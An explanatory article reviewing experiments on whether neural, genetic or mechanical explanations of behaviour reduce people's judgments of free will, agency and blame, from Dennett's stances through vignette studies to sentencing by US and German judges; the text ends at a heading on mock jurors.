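# How mechanistic explanations reduce people's attributions of agency

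## What are mechanistic explanations and attributions of agency?

A mechanistic explanation explains a system's behaviour by its parts and how they affect one another, without mentioning beliefs, desires or goals. An attribution of agency is the judgment that something acts on goals or intentions. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether people who learn that a behaviour has neural, genetic or mechanical causes come to see it as less intended, less free or less blameworthy. Some experiments found that they do, and others found no such effect. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence, since people often describe a language model as a program that merely predicts the next fragment of text.

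### One act, three explanations

Suppose a man punches another man outside a bar. A physiologist could give a mechanistic explanation, tracing the punch to contracting muscles, the muscles to motor neurons, and the neurons to earlier activity in the brain. A biologist might give a teleological explanation, saying that aggression of this kind deters rivals. Teleological explanations account for something by the purpose or function it serves, whether or not a mind is involved. A friend of the attacker might give a mentalistic explanation, saying that he wanted revenge for an insult and believed he had found the person who delivered it. Mentalistic explanations account for behaviour by what the agent believes, wants or intends.

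An explanation can mention a mental state without being mentalistic in this sense. In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a man whose desire for revenge might give him ulcers or might lead him to follow his enemy to Burma. The desire makes the journey reasonable, given what the man believes. It doesn't make the ulcers reasonable, and if he drank a quart of gin a day, that would explain them just as well.

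Mentalistic explanations are most useful when behaviour varies but its aim stays the same. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single physiological explanation covers all of these episodes and nothing else, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. A thermostat closes one switch by one route, so by this test there is little reason to say that it wants anything.

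### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the best-known account of how such descriptions fit together. Dennett imagined playing a chess computer and asked how one might predict its next move.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the printed reply. Someone taking the design stance predicts from what each part is for, assuming that nothing breaks. The parts may be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that generates strategies. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will make the best move available given its information and goals. By 1971 this was already the only practical way to play against the strongest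 programs, because even their designers could no longer predict their moves from the design stance.

A prediction from the design stance fails if a fuse blows, which one can foresee only from the physical stance. A prediction from the intentional stance fails then too, and also when the program plays badly.

The same computer can be described in all three ways. Dennett suggests that an opponent will take the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance, and that one person can switch between them without contradiction. When he calls the computer an intentional system, he means only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it yields good predictions. He leaves open whether it "really" has them. Goal-directedness can be defined similarly, as how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it selects actions to bring about some outcome.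 Researchers can then test for goal-directedness without first settling whether the system is conscious.

The stances match the kinds of explanation only roughly. Dennett calls the notion of function behind the design stance teleological, yet most people would call a wiring diagram a mechanical description. Many accounts of how something works combine the two, listing parts and causes along with what each part is for.

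### The judgments that experiments measure

Experiments in this field ask about several different things, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

| Judgment | A question about the punch |
|---|---|
| Intention | Did he hit the other man on purpose? |
| Free will | Did he do it of his own free will? |
| Moral responsibility | Is he the kind of agent who can deserve praise or blame for it? |
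| Blame | How much blame does he deserve? |
| Punishment | What penalty should he receive? |
| Mind | How capable is he of making plans, or of feeling pain? |

The answers can differ. A man who throws the punch because someone is threatening his child means to hit, but many people would hesitate to say he acts freely. A careless driver may deserve blame for an injury he never intended. A court may lengthen a sentence to deter others, a reason unrelated to how much blame the offender deserves.

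Philosophers define some of these notions in terms of others. Nahmias (2012), in *Free will and responsibility*, defines free will as the capacities for choice and control that an agent needs to be morally responsible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that this usually means "basic desert" responsibility, in which a person deserves praise or blame regardless of any good that praising or blaming might do. Survey participants don't have these definitions in front of them. They may also hold a general belief about free will that doesn't affect how they judge a particular person. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) changed people's general belief in free will and found no effect on their moral judgments, but changing how much capacity for choice a particular agent seemed to have had a strong effect.

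Much later work on judgments of mind starts from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The paper analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, people answered a single question about the pairs, such as which character was more able to feel pain. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together, reduced 18 mental capacities to two dimensions, which the researchers named experience and agency. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while agency covers self-control, memory and planning.

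God scored high on agency and low on experience. Theriault and Young (2014) write that people may credit a robot with complex goals but doubt that it feels pain, while they readily credit a baby with sensations but see that it can do little to form or carry out intentions. The two dimensions were also linked to different moral judgments. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, while how painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. With only 13 characters, these correlations are rough, but the contrast is large.

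"Agency" in this scheme is broader than the judgment that something acts on goals. It also includes telling right from wrong and understanding how others feel. Desire, however, belongs more to experience than to agency. In *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray and colleagues report that its loadings, which show how closely a capacity follows each dimension, are 0.76 on experience and 0.64 on agency. This may be because the survey defined desire as longing or hoping for things. Planning, defined as making plans and working toward a goal, is the capacity closest to goal-directedness, but it also has a loading of 0.55 on experience. When a later study reports that people saw "less agency" in something, the meaning depends on which of these capacities the researchers asked about.

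### Determinism, mechanism and idle mental states

Three claims about behaviour are often confused. Determinism is the claim that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Mechanism, as applied to people, is the claim that physical causes in the brain and body suffice to produce every movement. Epiphenomenalism is the claim that mental states such as wanting and deciding occur but have no effect on what the body does. Of the three, only epiphenomenalism implies that a wish for revenge can't cause a punch. Psychologists use the term "bypassing" for the belief that a person's thoughts and desires have no effect on what they do.

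Determinism does not entail epiphenomenalism. If the insult was bound to produce the wish, and the wish was bound to produce the punch, then the punch was fully determined, but the wish still caused it. Nahmias points out that epiphenomenalism could also be true in a world full of chance events.

A slip of logic makes determinism look more menacing than it is. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, sets it out in symbols. Let P₀ be the past, L the laws of nature, P the present state of affairs, and □ "necessarily". Determinism is then

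□[(P₀ and L) → P],

which is to say that, necessarily, given that past and those laws, this present follows. Fatalism is the much stronger claim □P, that this present had to come about whatever the past had been. If determinism is true, it may still be the case that the man would have kept his hands in his pockets had he not wanted revenge. Under fatalism he would have thrown the punch regardless.

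Mechanism does not entail determinism. Roskies, in *Neuroscientific challenges to free will and responsibility*, observes that in the best current models, neurons fire partly at random. Brain science cannot determine whether that randomness is real or hides some deeper order, which is a question for physics.

It is harder to say whether mechanism entails epiphenomenalism, but some philosophers have thought it entails something close to that. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Norman Malcolm described a boy running after a ball and a technician who could predict every movement of the boy's limbs from his nervous system alone, without considering where the ball was. Malcolm argued that if such demonstrations became common, we should stop thinking of other people's behaviour as influenced by desires and intentions. In a postscript, he admitted that he had not proved the two kinds of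 explanation incompatible. He added that a sequence of movements "loses the aspect of action" for him once he thinks of it as neurally caused, and wondered whether a false picture might be responsible. Experimenters later tested whether ordinary people have much the same tendency.

Dennett replied that the persuasive examples work because the mechanism short-circuits the person's perception and reasoning, not simply because there is a mechanism. In one example, a man appears to aim a kick at someone, but a doctor shows that a freak epileptic discharge set off his leg. We rightly stop attributing a purpose to the kick. The presence of nerve impulses can't be the reason, since they also move the leg in a deliberate kick. When a man throws a vengeful punch, the causes include his hearing and understanding the insult, and a timely apology might have altered them, so finding the neurons involved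 gives no reason to think that he was beyond persuasion.

Moving from mechanism to epiphenomenalism requires further premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) notes that even if every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, some effects might also have mental causes. The argument against a separate, non-physical mind therefore adds that behaviour does not regularly have two independent sets of causes. And if the wish for revenge is itself realised in a state of the man's brain, it may be among the physical causes rather than an alternative to them.

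Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, defends a related principle: no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Kim still allows a single act to have a mechanistic and a purposive explanation, provided they are not both complete and independent. *Mechanism and purpose* rejects the principle outright. It argues that a mechanism relates a cause to its effect while a purpose relates a goal to the means of reaching it, so each explanation can be complete in its own right. The dispute remains open. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, describe a common defence of mental causes that relies on an interventionist view of causation, roughly the view that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. They report that several philosophers have recently challenged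 this defence. Because the parties disagree about the theory of causation, a more detailed scan of the man's brain would not settle the dispute.

### How to read a vignette experiment

Most of the evidence on human behaviour comes from vignettes, which are short invented stories followed by questions. In a between-subjects design, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to read only one version of the story. The groups should then be alike on average, so the experimenter can attribute a large enough difference in their answers to the difference between the stories.

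For example, in a 2006 paper, Nahmias asked students to imagine Erta, a planet much like Earth whose scientists have discovered the complete causes of its inhabitants' decisions. In one version, neuroscientists trace every decision to chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain. In the other, psychologists trace them to thoughts, desires and plans. In both versions, these causes in turn result from genes and surroundings. Of the students who read the neural version, 4 of 22 (18%) said that the Ertans act of their own free will, compared with 18 of 25 (72%) who read the psychological version.

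An effect size measures how large such a difference is, and here it is 54 percentage points. Because the groups were small, this estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 30 to 78 points. When participants answer on a rating scale, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. At 0.2, the groups overlap so much that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group only about 56% of the time.

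The size of an effect also depends on which participants the researcher counts. Nahmias excluded students who failed comprehension questions about the scenario. In the neural version, roughly a third failed, and about three quarters of those had said that the Ertans were free. Including them would raise the share giving that answer in that version from 18% to around 37% and shrink the gap to about 35 points. Excluding them is defensible because many seem to have been answering about real people instead of Ertans. But excluding people after random assignment can make the groups differ, and here the failures mattered in only one version.

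It is also unclear what causes the difference. Nahmias's two stories differ in more than whether they describe neurons or thoughts, since one mentions the Ertans' "physical environment" and the other their "upbringing". He also concedes that readers of the psychological version may have assumed that Ertans freely choose their thoughts, despite what the story told them. Small changes in wording can greatly affect people's answers in this field. Nichols and Knobe found that people mostly denied responsibility in a deterministic world when asked in the abstract, but mostly affirmed it when asked about a man who had murdered his family.

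Even a large and clean difference between the groups' answers does not show which group judged correctly. That depends on whether the neural explanation gives a good reason to doubt the Ertans' freedom.

A null result, where the difference is too small to rule out chance, takes just as much care to interpret. If a mechanistic description lowered ratings by a d of 0.2, an experiment with 50 people per group would miss the effect about five times in six. Detecting it four times in five would require nearly 400 people per group. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. A null result from a large study can be strong evidence against a big effect, though a small effect may still exist.

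## Do people judge a decision less free when its neural causes are described?

Nahmias designed the Erta experiment to find out what troubles people about a fully caused decision. Both versions of the story are deterministic, yet most readers of the psychological version still called the Ertans free. This is evidence against the assumption, common among philosophers, that determinism is what troubles people. Answers about responsibility followed the same pattern. In the psychological version, 17 of 22 students (77%) said that Ertans deserve credit or blame for what they do, compared with 4 of 21 (19%) in the neural version.

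Earlier surveys by Nahmias and his collaborators had also found that most people see no conflict between determinism and freedom. Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* describes one of their stories, in which a supercomputer uses the laws of nature to predict, 20 years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank on a certain day, and he does. Asked whether Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, 76% of participants said yes. Of those asked whether he was morally blameworthy, 83% said yes. The robbery is as inevitable as anything that happens on Erta, but participants read nothing about Jeremy's neurons. Nahmias predicted that a neural account of decisions would trouble people just as much even if it left room for chance.

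### Chemical imbalances and abusive parents

Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran repeated the comparison between neural and psychological causes in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* (2007), setting some scenarios in an imagined world and others in our own. Participants were significantly more likely to grant free will and responsibility when the causes were psychological, Nahmias and Thompson report in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*. In *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, Adleberg (2013) quotes one participant's reason for denying responsibility: "it wasn't you, it was the chemical reaction that did it". FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, and classes it as successful.

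All of these scenarios stipulate that something completely causes every decision, but nobody hears that about a real person. Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, used more familiar causes. They gave college students and suburban residents short accounts of bad behaviour, each with a cause in the person's background that was either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or experiential, such as abusive parents.

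The researchers also varied how uniformly the cause leads to the behaviour, and whether the behaviour responds to deterrence. Both facts bear on whether a person could have held back. If nearly everyone with a certain imbalance becomes violent, for example, it is probably hard to resist. Yet both affected judgments of blame less than the type of cause did. Participants excused physiologically caused behaviour more, called it "automatic" more often, and were less likely to consider willpower and character relevant to it. Whether the behaviour responded to deterrence made a significant difference only when the cause was physiological. Perhaps participants assumed that someone with abusive parents could still respond to a threat of punishment, but needed to be told whether someone with an imbalance could.

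A chemical imbalance and a bad childhood also differ in timing. The imbalance is presumably still there when the person acts, while the abuse may have ended decades earlier, and that alone could make the imbalance a better excuse. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in the Erta scenario, even though the participants were different and the causes were ones people encounter in ordinary life.

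### Do people think that neural causes bypass the mind?

Nahmias uses the term "bypassing" to explain why people judge a decision less free when its neural causes are described. They infer from the neural account that the person's own thoughts made no difference. If they believe this, it makes sense for them to withhold blame, and their only mistake is the inference.

In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) tried to measure this inference. Their participants read about deterministic universes rather than brains. Some read Nichols and Knobe's description of Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything, and Universe B, where human decisions are the one exception. Others read about Universe C, which starts repeatedly from the same conditions and always turns out the same way.

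Participants then rated their agreement, on a six-point scale, with seven statements that Rose and Nichols reproduce in *The Lesson of Bypassing*. Three concerned free will, moral responsibility and blame. The other four measured bypassing, the idea that a person's decisions, wants or beliefs have "no effect on what they end up doing", or that a person has no control over what they do. The two sets of answers correlated at −0.73, so people who saw more bypassing tended to attribute less free will, responsibility and blame.

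Murray and Nahmias then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another by way of a third. Let X be the description a participant read, M the bypassing score, and Y the score for freedom and responsibility. The analysis estimates three equations:

Y = cX + error

M = aX + error

Y = c′X + bM + error.

Here c is how much the description changes judgments of freedom overall, and c′ is how much it changes them among people with the same bypassing score. In the data, a and b were clearly different from zero and c′ was not, which suggests that the description affects judgments of freedom through bypassing.

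Murray and Nahmias also tried to reduce bypassing answers directly by adding a statement that people's mental states do affect what they do. Ratings of freedom and responsibility rose, which supports their explanation. But among people who read about Universe A, the statement reduced the share giving bypassing answers only from 66% to 49%. Murray and Nahmias suggest that these readers were confused by a scenario that seemed to contradict itself.

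The statement about control is a weak point in the measure. People who think determinism rules out control will agree with it, even if they believe that desires cause actions in the ordinary way. Their answer reflects a position on free will that many philosophers share, not a misunderstanding of determinism.

### Which judgment comes first?

Rose and Nichols argue that Murray and Nahmias have the causal order backwards, and that people first conclude that nobody in a deterministic universe has free will, then agree that decisions there have no effect. Mediation analysis can't rule this out, because it assumes a causal direction instead of testing for one. Murray and Nahmias also found mediation when they swapped the two variables in their own data.

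The two orders make different predictions. If bypassing comes first, then among people with the same bypassing score, which universe they judged should not predict their views on free will. If free will comes first, then among people with the same views on free will, which universe they judged should not predict their bypassing scores. Rose and Nichols asked 60 people about either Universe A or Universe B and tested both models. A low p-value in this test counts against a model. The model with free will and responsibility first fitted the data (χ² = 0.90, p = 0.34), while the model with bypassing first did not (χ² = 10.31, p = 0.001).

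That is evidence for their order, though from a small sample. The test is also valid only if nothing unmeasured influences both answers. Someone alarmed by determinism might deny freedom and agree with gloomy statements about decisions, without either answer causing the other.

People told about a deterministic universe also seem to treat human decisions differently from other events. They say that a volcano's eruption in such a universe still depends on the physical processes preceding it. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, participants tended to reject the idea that a computer's program and data have no effect on what it does. Rose and Nichols point out that the bypassing account doesn't predict this difference, because people who confuse determinism with fatalism should think that nothing in a deterministic universe depends on what came just before it.

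In a second experiment, with 95 people, Rose and Nichols compared three events in a deterministic universe: a man choosing French fries, a man adding 39 and 6, and an earthquake toppling a tree. People rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the preceding thoughts, numbers or tremors have no effect. Agreement averaged 4.75 for the decision, 3.50 for the sum and 2.00 for the tree. In the decision group, 47% said that nobody in this universe makes decisions, and they agreed more strongly than the others that the thoughts have no effect. Rose and Nichols conclude that many people regard a decision as undetermined by definition. When such people agree that decisions have no effect, they may mean that there are no decisions.

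Nahmias and Thompson explain the special treatment of decisions differently. Readers of the Nichols and Knobe scenario learn that Universe B differs from Universe A only in its human decisions, which "do not have to happen the way they do". That wording might suggest that decisions in Universe A will happen no matter what anyone thinks. This explanation is plausible for experiments that contrast the two universes, but participants in Rose and Nichols's second experiment never read about Universe B, and the difference between decisions and trees was still large.

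An older survey by Nahmias gives some reason to doubt that people think only decisions are undetermined. He asked 99 students to imagine the universe starting over from exactly the same conditions, and to say whether lightning would hit the same tree and whether a woman would again choose vanilla ice cream or steal the same necklace. Only nine said that the lightning would strike the same way every time but the human choices would not. However, the question was whether "everything" would happen the same way, so some students may have said no about the lightning because they were thinking of what people might do.

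Bear and Knobe (2015), in *What Do People Find Incompatible With Causal Determinism?*, found that people see some human behaviours as more compatible with determinism than others. They described a deterministic universe to 450 people and asked each to rate, from 1 to 7, whether one of 30 behaviours could happen there.

| Behaviour | Average agreement that it is possible |
|---|---|
| Having the willpower to resist eating a steak | 2.86 |
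| Suddenly changing one's mind about a plan | 2.93 |
| Thinking twice about doing something immoral | 3.69 |
| Wanting to go to the grocery store and therefore driving there | 5.00 |
| Believing that it is raining and grabbing an umbrella | 5.07 |
| Composing complicated music | 5.40 |
| Falling in love | 6.06 |

The store and umbrella cases count against the simplest version of the bypassing account. In each, a want or a belief leads to an action, and people mostly accepted that this could happen in a deterministic universe, so they can't have thought that determinism stops all wants and beliefs from affecting what people do.

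Bear and Knobe asked other participants to rate the same behaviours on features that might explain the pattern. Ratings of how much a behaviour required control over instinct predicted the answers (a correlation of −0.67). Whether it was uniquely human, unpredictable or dependent on reasoning did not predict them, and neither did whether it came purely from physical processes, once they took the other features into account. In later experiments they described the distinction as one between passive behaviour, in which a person goes with the flow, and active behaviour, in which a person seizes control and changes course. On this view, people should find a punch thrown in anger easier to imagine in a deterministic universe than the effort of holding it back.

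The descriptions of these universes didn't mention the brain, so the dispute over what comes first is about determinism and bears only indirectly on neural explanations. An experiment with brain scanners is more directly relevant.

### A scanner that predicts every decision

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), asked whether perfect prediction of decisions from brain activity would make people reject free will. Most people did not reject it unless the story also raised the possibility of manipulation. Nahmias and Thompson give detailed results for one such scenario.

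In a fictional scenario, a woman named Jill wears a lightweight brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict everything she will think or decide before she is aware of it, and they are always right. They foresee how she will vote for president and governor. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they foresee that too. All human mental activity in the scenario is based entirely on brain activity, but the neuroscientists can't change what Jill's brain does.

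Of the 122 students whose answers counted, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90% agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed. In another version, which 166 people read, the scientists could also alter Jill's brain activity without her knowledge, and sometimes did. Of these readers, 80% denied that she had free will in the decisions the scientists altered.

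| What the story describes | Answer about free will |
|---|---|
| Neural processes completely cause the Ertans' decisions | 18% say they are free |
| Thoughts, desires and plans completely cause the Ertans' decisions | 72% say they are free |
| Scientists predict Jill's vote from her brain activity | 91% say she is free |
| Scientists change Jill's decision by altering her brain activity | 80% say she is not free |

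Jill's story differs from the neural version of Erta in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference matters. Jill's story follows one person as she considers how to vote, while the Erta story describes a population in general. Jill's story presents brain activity as the basis of her thinking, while the Erta story traces decisions to chemical reactions and doesn't mention thoughts. The scientists in Jill's story mostly make predictions, while those in the Erta story have found complete causes.

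About two thirds of the students (66%) agreed that the technology would show that particular brain states cause each decision, and they were no less likely than the rest to call Jill free. Merely believing in neural causes therefore seems to have little effect on whether people see a decision as free, though believing that those causes leave no role for reasons may have a large effect. Only 21% agreed that Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did, and answers to bypassing questions like this one correlated at 0.59 with answers about freedom and responsibility. As before, the correlation does not show which belief came first.

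Knobe interprets such results differently. He thinks that people picture a self outside the ordinary chain of causes, and that a concrete story leads them to fall back on this picture without noticing that it conflicts with the story. On his view, people who read about Jill called her free because they did not really absorb what the scanner implied.

Nahmias and Thompson reply that 80% of the students thought the technology possible. The rest mostly mentioned the brain's complexity, the cost, or moral and legal limits, and none said that the scanner would miss a soul or a non-physical mind. They also cite a survey of 330 Americans in which 82% agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30% agreed that people without immaterial souls would lack free will. So many people may believe in souls without thinking that free will depends on them.

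This weakens Knobe's case but doesn't refute it, because people can accept that the scanner is possible without thinking through what that means. A third of the students did not agree that the scanner would show that brain states cause each decision, although they had read in the story that everything a person thinks or does is based on brain activity.

### Changing general beliefs about free will

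If neural explanations can make an imagined person seem less free, reading about neuroscience might also make people less eager to punish in general. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) tested this in four studies in *Free Will and Punishment*, focusing on retribution, which is punishment given because the offender deserves it rather than to deter or reform.

In an initial survey of 244 Americans, stronger belief in free will predicted more support for retribution. A person one standard deviation higher in belief was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in support (standardised coefficient 0.24). Belief in free will did not predict support for punishment justified by its benefits to society (−0.02). The coefficient for retribution fell to 0.16 once the researchers adjusted for age, religion, politics and other traits.

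The second study was an experiment with 46 students. Half read a passage in which Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, rejects free will and presents people as mechanisms. The others read an unrelated passage from the same book. All of them then recommended a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. In the story, the man would first undergo a treatment that almost guaranteed he wouldn't reoffend, and detaining him longer wouldn't deter anyone else, so any further prison time could only be retribution. Students who had read the passage rejecting free will recommended about five years on average, and the others about ten (d = 0.82). Because the sample was so small, the 95% interval for d is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.4.

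Crick's passage argues openly against free will, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of a neural explanation. In the third study, 88 undergraduates read popular-science articles that mentioned neither free will nor morality. Some read about brain research, the rest about nuclear power and headache remedies. The neuroscience readers gave the offender shorter sentences (d = 0.45) and less blame (5.48 against 6.03 out of 7). But their articles described brain-imaging studies in which people's movements did not match their sense of having intended them. A reader could easily conclude that conscious intentions come too late to affect what people do, which is close to bypassing. We can't tell from this experiment whether an article on, say, how neurons store memories would have had the same effect.

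The fourth study followed students through a ten-week course. Among those taking introductory neuroscience, the average recommended sentence fell from 3.41 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale. Among geography students it fell less, from 3.32 to 3.08, and the change was not statistically significant. However, the difference between the two classes' changes was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64). Neuroscience students who felt they had learned more about the brain became more lenient, but their grades did not predict a change in leniency. The study is therefore poor evidence that the course changed anyone's view of punishment.

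People might also accept such explanations because they are convenient. Shariff and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had read arguments against free will were more likely to cheat, steal and behave aggressively, possibly because the arguments gave them an excuse. Self-interest can't explain why Shariff's own participants were lenient toward a fictional killer, since they had nothing to gain from it. Wanting to punish someone may have the opposite effect and make people readier to think that person free. Cova mentions research in which people expressed more belief in free will just after reading about moral violations. Neither line of research directly compared how readily people accept a neural excuse for themselves and for others.

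Later work casts doubt on whether changing general beliefs about free will has much effect on anything else. Genschow and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts arguing against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations on average. But after correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, Genschow and colleagues found little evidence that this change affected attitudes or behaviour.

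A rough calculation shows why we should expect this. If a text lowers belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief is associated with 0.24 standard deviations of support for retribution, then the text should lower that support by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 3,000 people per group. Shariff and colleagues found effects of 0.45 and 0.82 with fewer than 50 per group. Imprecise questionnaires may make the link between belief and support for retribution look weaker than it is, and the texts could also affect that support in some other way. But general belief in free will is unlikely to account for effects that large.

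Monroe and colleagues found no effect when they changed people's general beliefs about free will, which is consistent with this account. In their stories about particular agents, perceived capacity for choice accounted for the link between free will and blame. A person may accept a magazine article's claim that free will is an illusion and still ask, as people ordinarily do, whether an offender could have chosen otherwise.

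### When the effect appears

The effect is clearest in scenarios where neural processes seem to replace the person's reasons. Nahmias and Thompson argue that people withhold responsibility when they think something other than the agent's reasons fully caused the behaviour. Readers of the Erta story could easily think this, because it lists chemical reactions as complete causes and doesn't mention what Ertans want. When scientists rewire Jill's vote, they do override her reasons. Even the possibility of interference had some effect. Among people who read that the scientists could alter Jill's brain but left her vote alone, 74% said she was free, compared with 91% of those who read that interference was impossible.

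People are also more likely to deny responsibility when the question is abstract. In Nichols and Knobe's original study, 86% said that nobody in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, but 72% held the man who murdered his family there fully responsible. This may be one reason people hold the Ertans less responsible than Jill. It may also mean that neural evidence about a particular defendant need not have the effect the Erta experiment suggests.

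Nichols and Knobe thought that emotion explained the gap, because a murder makes people want to punish. They found that 64% of people would hold a rapist in Universe A responsible, but only 23% would hold a tax cheat responsible. Others had trouble repeating that result. Cova reports that he and Adam Feltz pooled all the known attempts to repeat it and found only a very small effect of emotion. Cova and other colleagues gave concrete cases to patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia that blunts emotion. The patients held the agents responsible about as often as healthy people did.

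Nahmias and Thompson suggest instead that a concrete story shows someone acting for reasons, so readers are less likely to suppose that those reasons have no effect on what the person does. They propose testing this with a version of the story that keeps Jill, her vote and the scanner, but in which her brain states determine what she does regardless of what she believes she thinks or wants. If they are right, most readers of this version should no longer call her free.

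## Does genetic or brain evidence reduce blame and punishment?

Lawyers sometimes offer evidence about a defendant's genes or brain when a court is deciding on punishment. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything*, predicted that neuroscience would eventually transform criminal law. They expected, and welcomed, a shift from retribution to consequentialist punishment, which aims at a future good, such as deterring crime or confining dangerous people.

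Greene and Cohen do not think that neuroscience will refute any legal doctrine. Legal responsibility requires only a general capacity for rational choice, meaning that the defendant can act on his desires in light of his beliefs. Finding the neurons involved doesn't show that he lacks this capacity. The legal scholar Stephen Morse calls it "the fundamental psycholegal error" to think that a cause is an excuse in itself. Greene and Cohen accept this as an account of official legal doctrine, but they think that most people's intuitions about blame rest on a belief in a kind of free will outside the ordinary chain of causes. They predict that vivid brain science will make this belief hard to keep.

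Greene and Cohen imagine a Mr Puppet, whose genes and upbringing scientists have arranged so that he will become a criminal. Most readers want to excuse him at least partly, yet every criminal has genes and an upbringing that he didn't choose. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of lecture notes, objects that Greene and Cohen have only Mr Puppet to show that people think determinism rules out responsibility. The example is weak support, because readers may be reacting to the scientists' interference, as people seem to have done in the story of Jill and the brain scanner.

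Texts that attack free will in general have had little reliable effect on blame. Blakey (2017), in *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes*, reports that Monroe and colleagues found no effect whether the text appealed to genes and upbringing, an infallible brain scanner or destiny, and for offences from nude sunbathing to selling drugs. Blakey suggests that people give more weight to neuroscience when it applies narrowly. A rare disorder excuses only the few people who have it, whereas having a brain would excuse everyone. Accordingly, most courtroom experiments describe a single defendant with something wrong with him.

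### Judges in the United States and Germany

In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) asked 181 US state trial judges to sentence an imaginary man for aggravated battery. All the judges read psychiatric testimony that the man was a psychopath. Some also read that his psychopathy was related to a low-activity version of the MAOA gene, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down several of the brain's chemical messengers. The researchers also varied whether the prosecution or the defence presented the testimony.

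Judges who read about the gene imposed an average of 12.83 years, about 8% less than the 13.93 years imposed by the others, according to *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019). The share of judges who listed mitigating factors rose from 29.7% to 47.8%, according to the abstract quoted in MindBlog's *The mis-use of Science* (2012). But the judges who read about the gene did not rate the man as less free or less responsible, Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains* reports. Both groups also gave him far more than the nine years that real courts impose on average for this crime when the offender isn't a psychopath. The diagnosis seems to have lengthened his sentence considerably, and the evidence about the gene offset a little of that increase.

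The experiment compared a biological explanation with none, so it can't show whether another kind of explanation, such as a violent childhood, would have mitigated just as much (Cheung and Heine, 2015). Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues also cite legal scholars who object that the judges read that no treatment works for adult psychopaths, which invited them to think about future danger. These scholars also object that the case left out how genes and surroundings interact, which nearly all real genetic evidence includes. In the best-known study of MAOA, the low-activity version significantly raised the risk of antisocial behaviour among boys who had been maltreated, but not by itself.

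Fuss and colleagues repeated the experiment with 372 German judges in *Neurogenetic evidence in the courtroom* (2015). The genetic explanation significantly lowered the judges' estimates of the man's legal responsibility, but it did not change the average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the testimony, 23% of the judges who read about the gene ordered the man into a secure psychiatric hospital, compared with about 6% of those who did not. In Germany, such a commitment can last much longer than a prison term.

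The German judges found the man less responsible but did not shorten his sentence, while the American judges did the opposite. Fuss and colleagues attribute the difference to the legal systems. A German judge who doubts an offender's responsibility can send him to a hospital instead of shortening his prison sentence. That explanation is plausible, but the samples may differ too. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of German judges took part, and those interested in psychiatry may have been more likely to reply.

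Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues gave 317 German law students a case of manslaughter by a psychopath. One version attributed his psychopathy to a brain injury, another attributed it to the MAOA gene, and a third gave no explanation. On a scale from 1 (not legally responsible) to 3 (fully responsible), the students' ratings averaged 2.05 with the brain injury and 2.29 with no explanation, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The genetic explanation didn't significantly change ratings of legal responsibility. Average prison terms were slightly longer with either biological explanation (10.06 years for the injury and 10.54 for the gene, against 9.15), but these differences could easily be due to chance. Only 121 students gave a prison term, so the comparison of sentences is much weaker than the comparison of responsibility. The researchers also didn't assign the explanations at random.

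### Mock jurors and brain images

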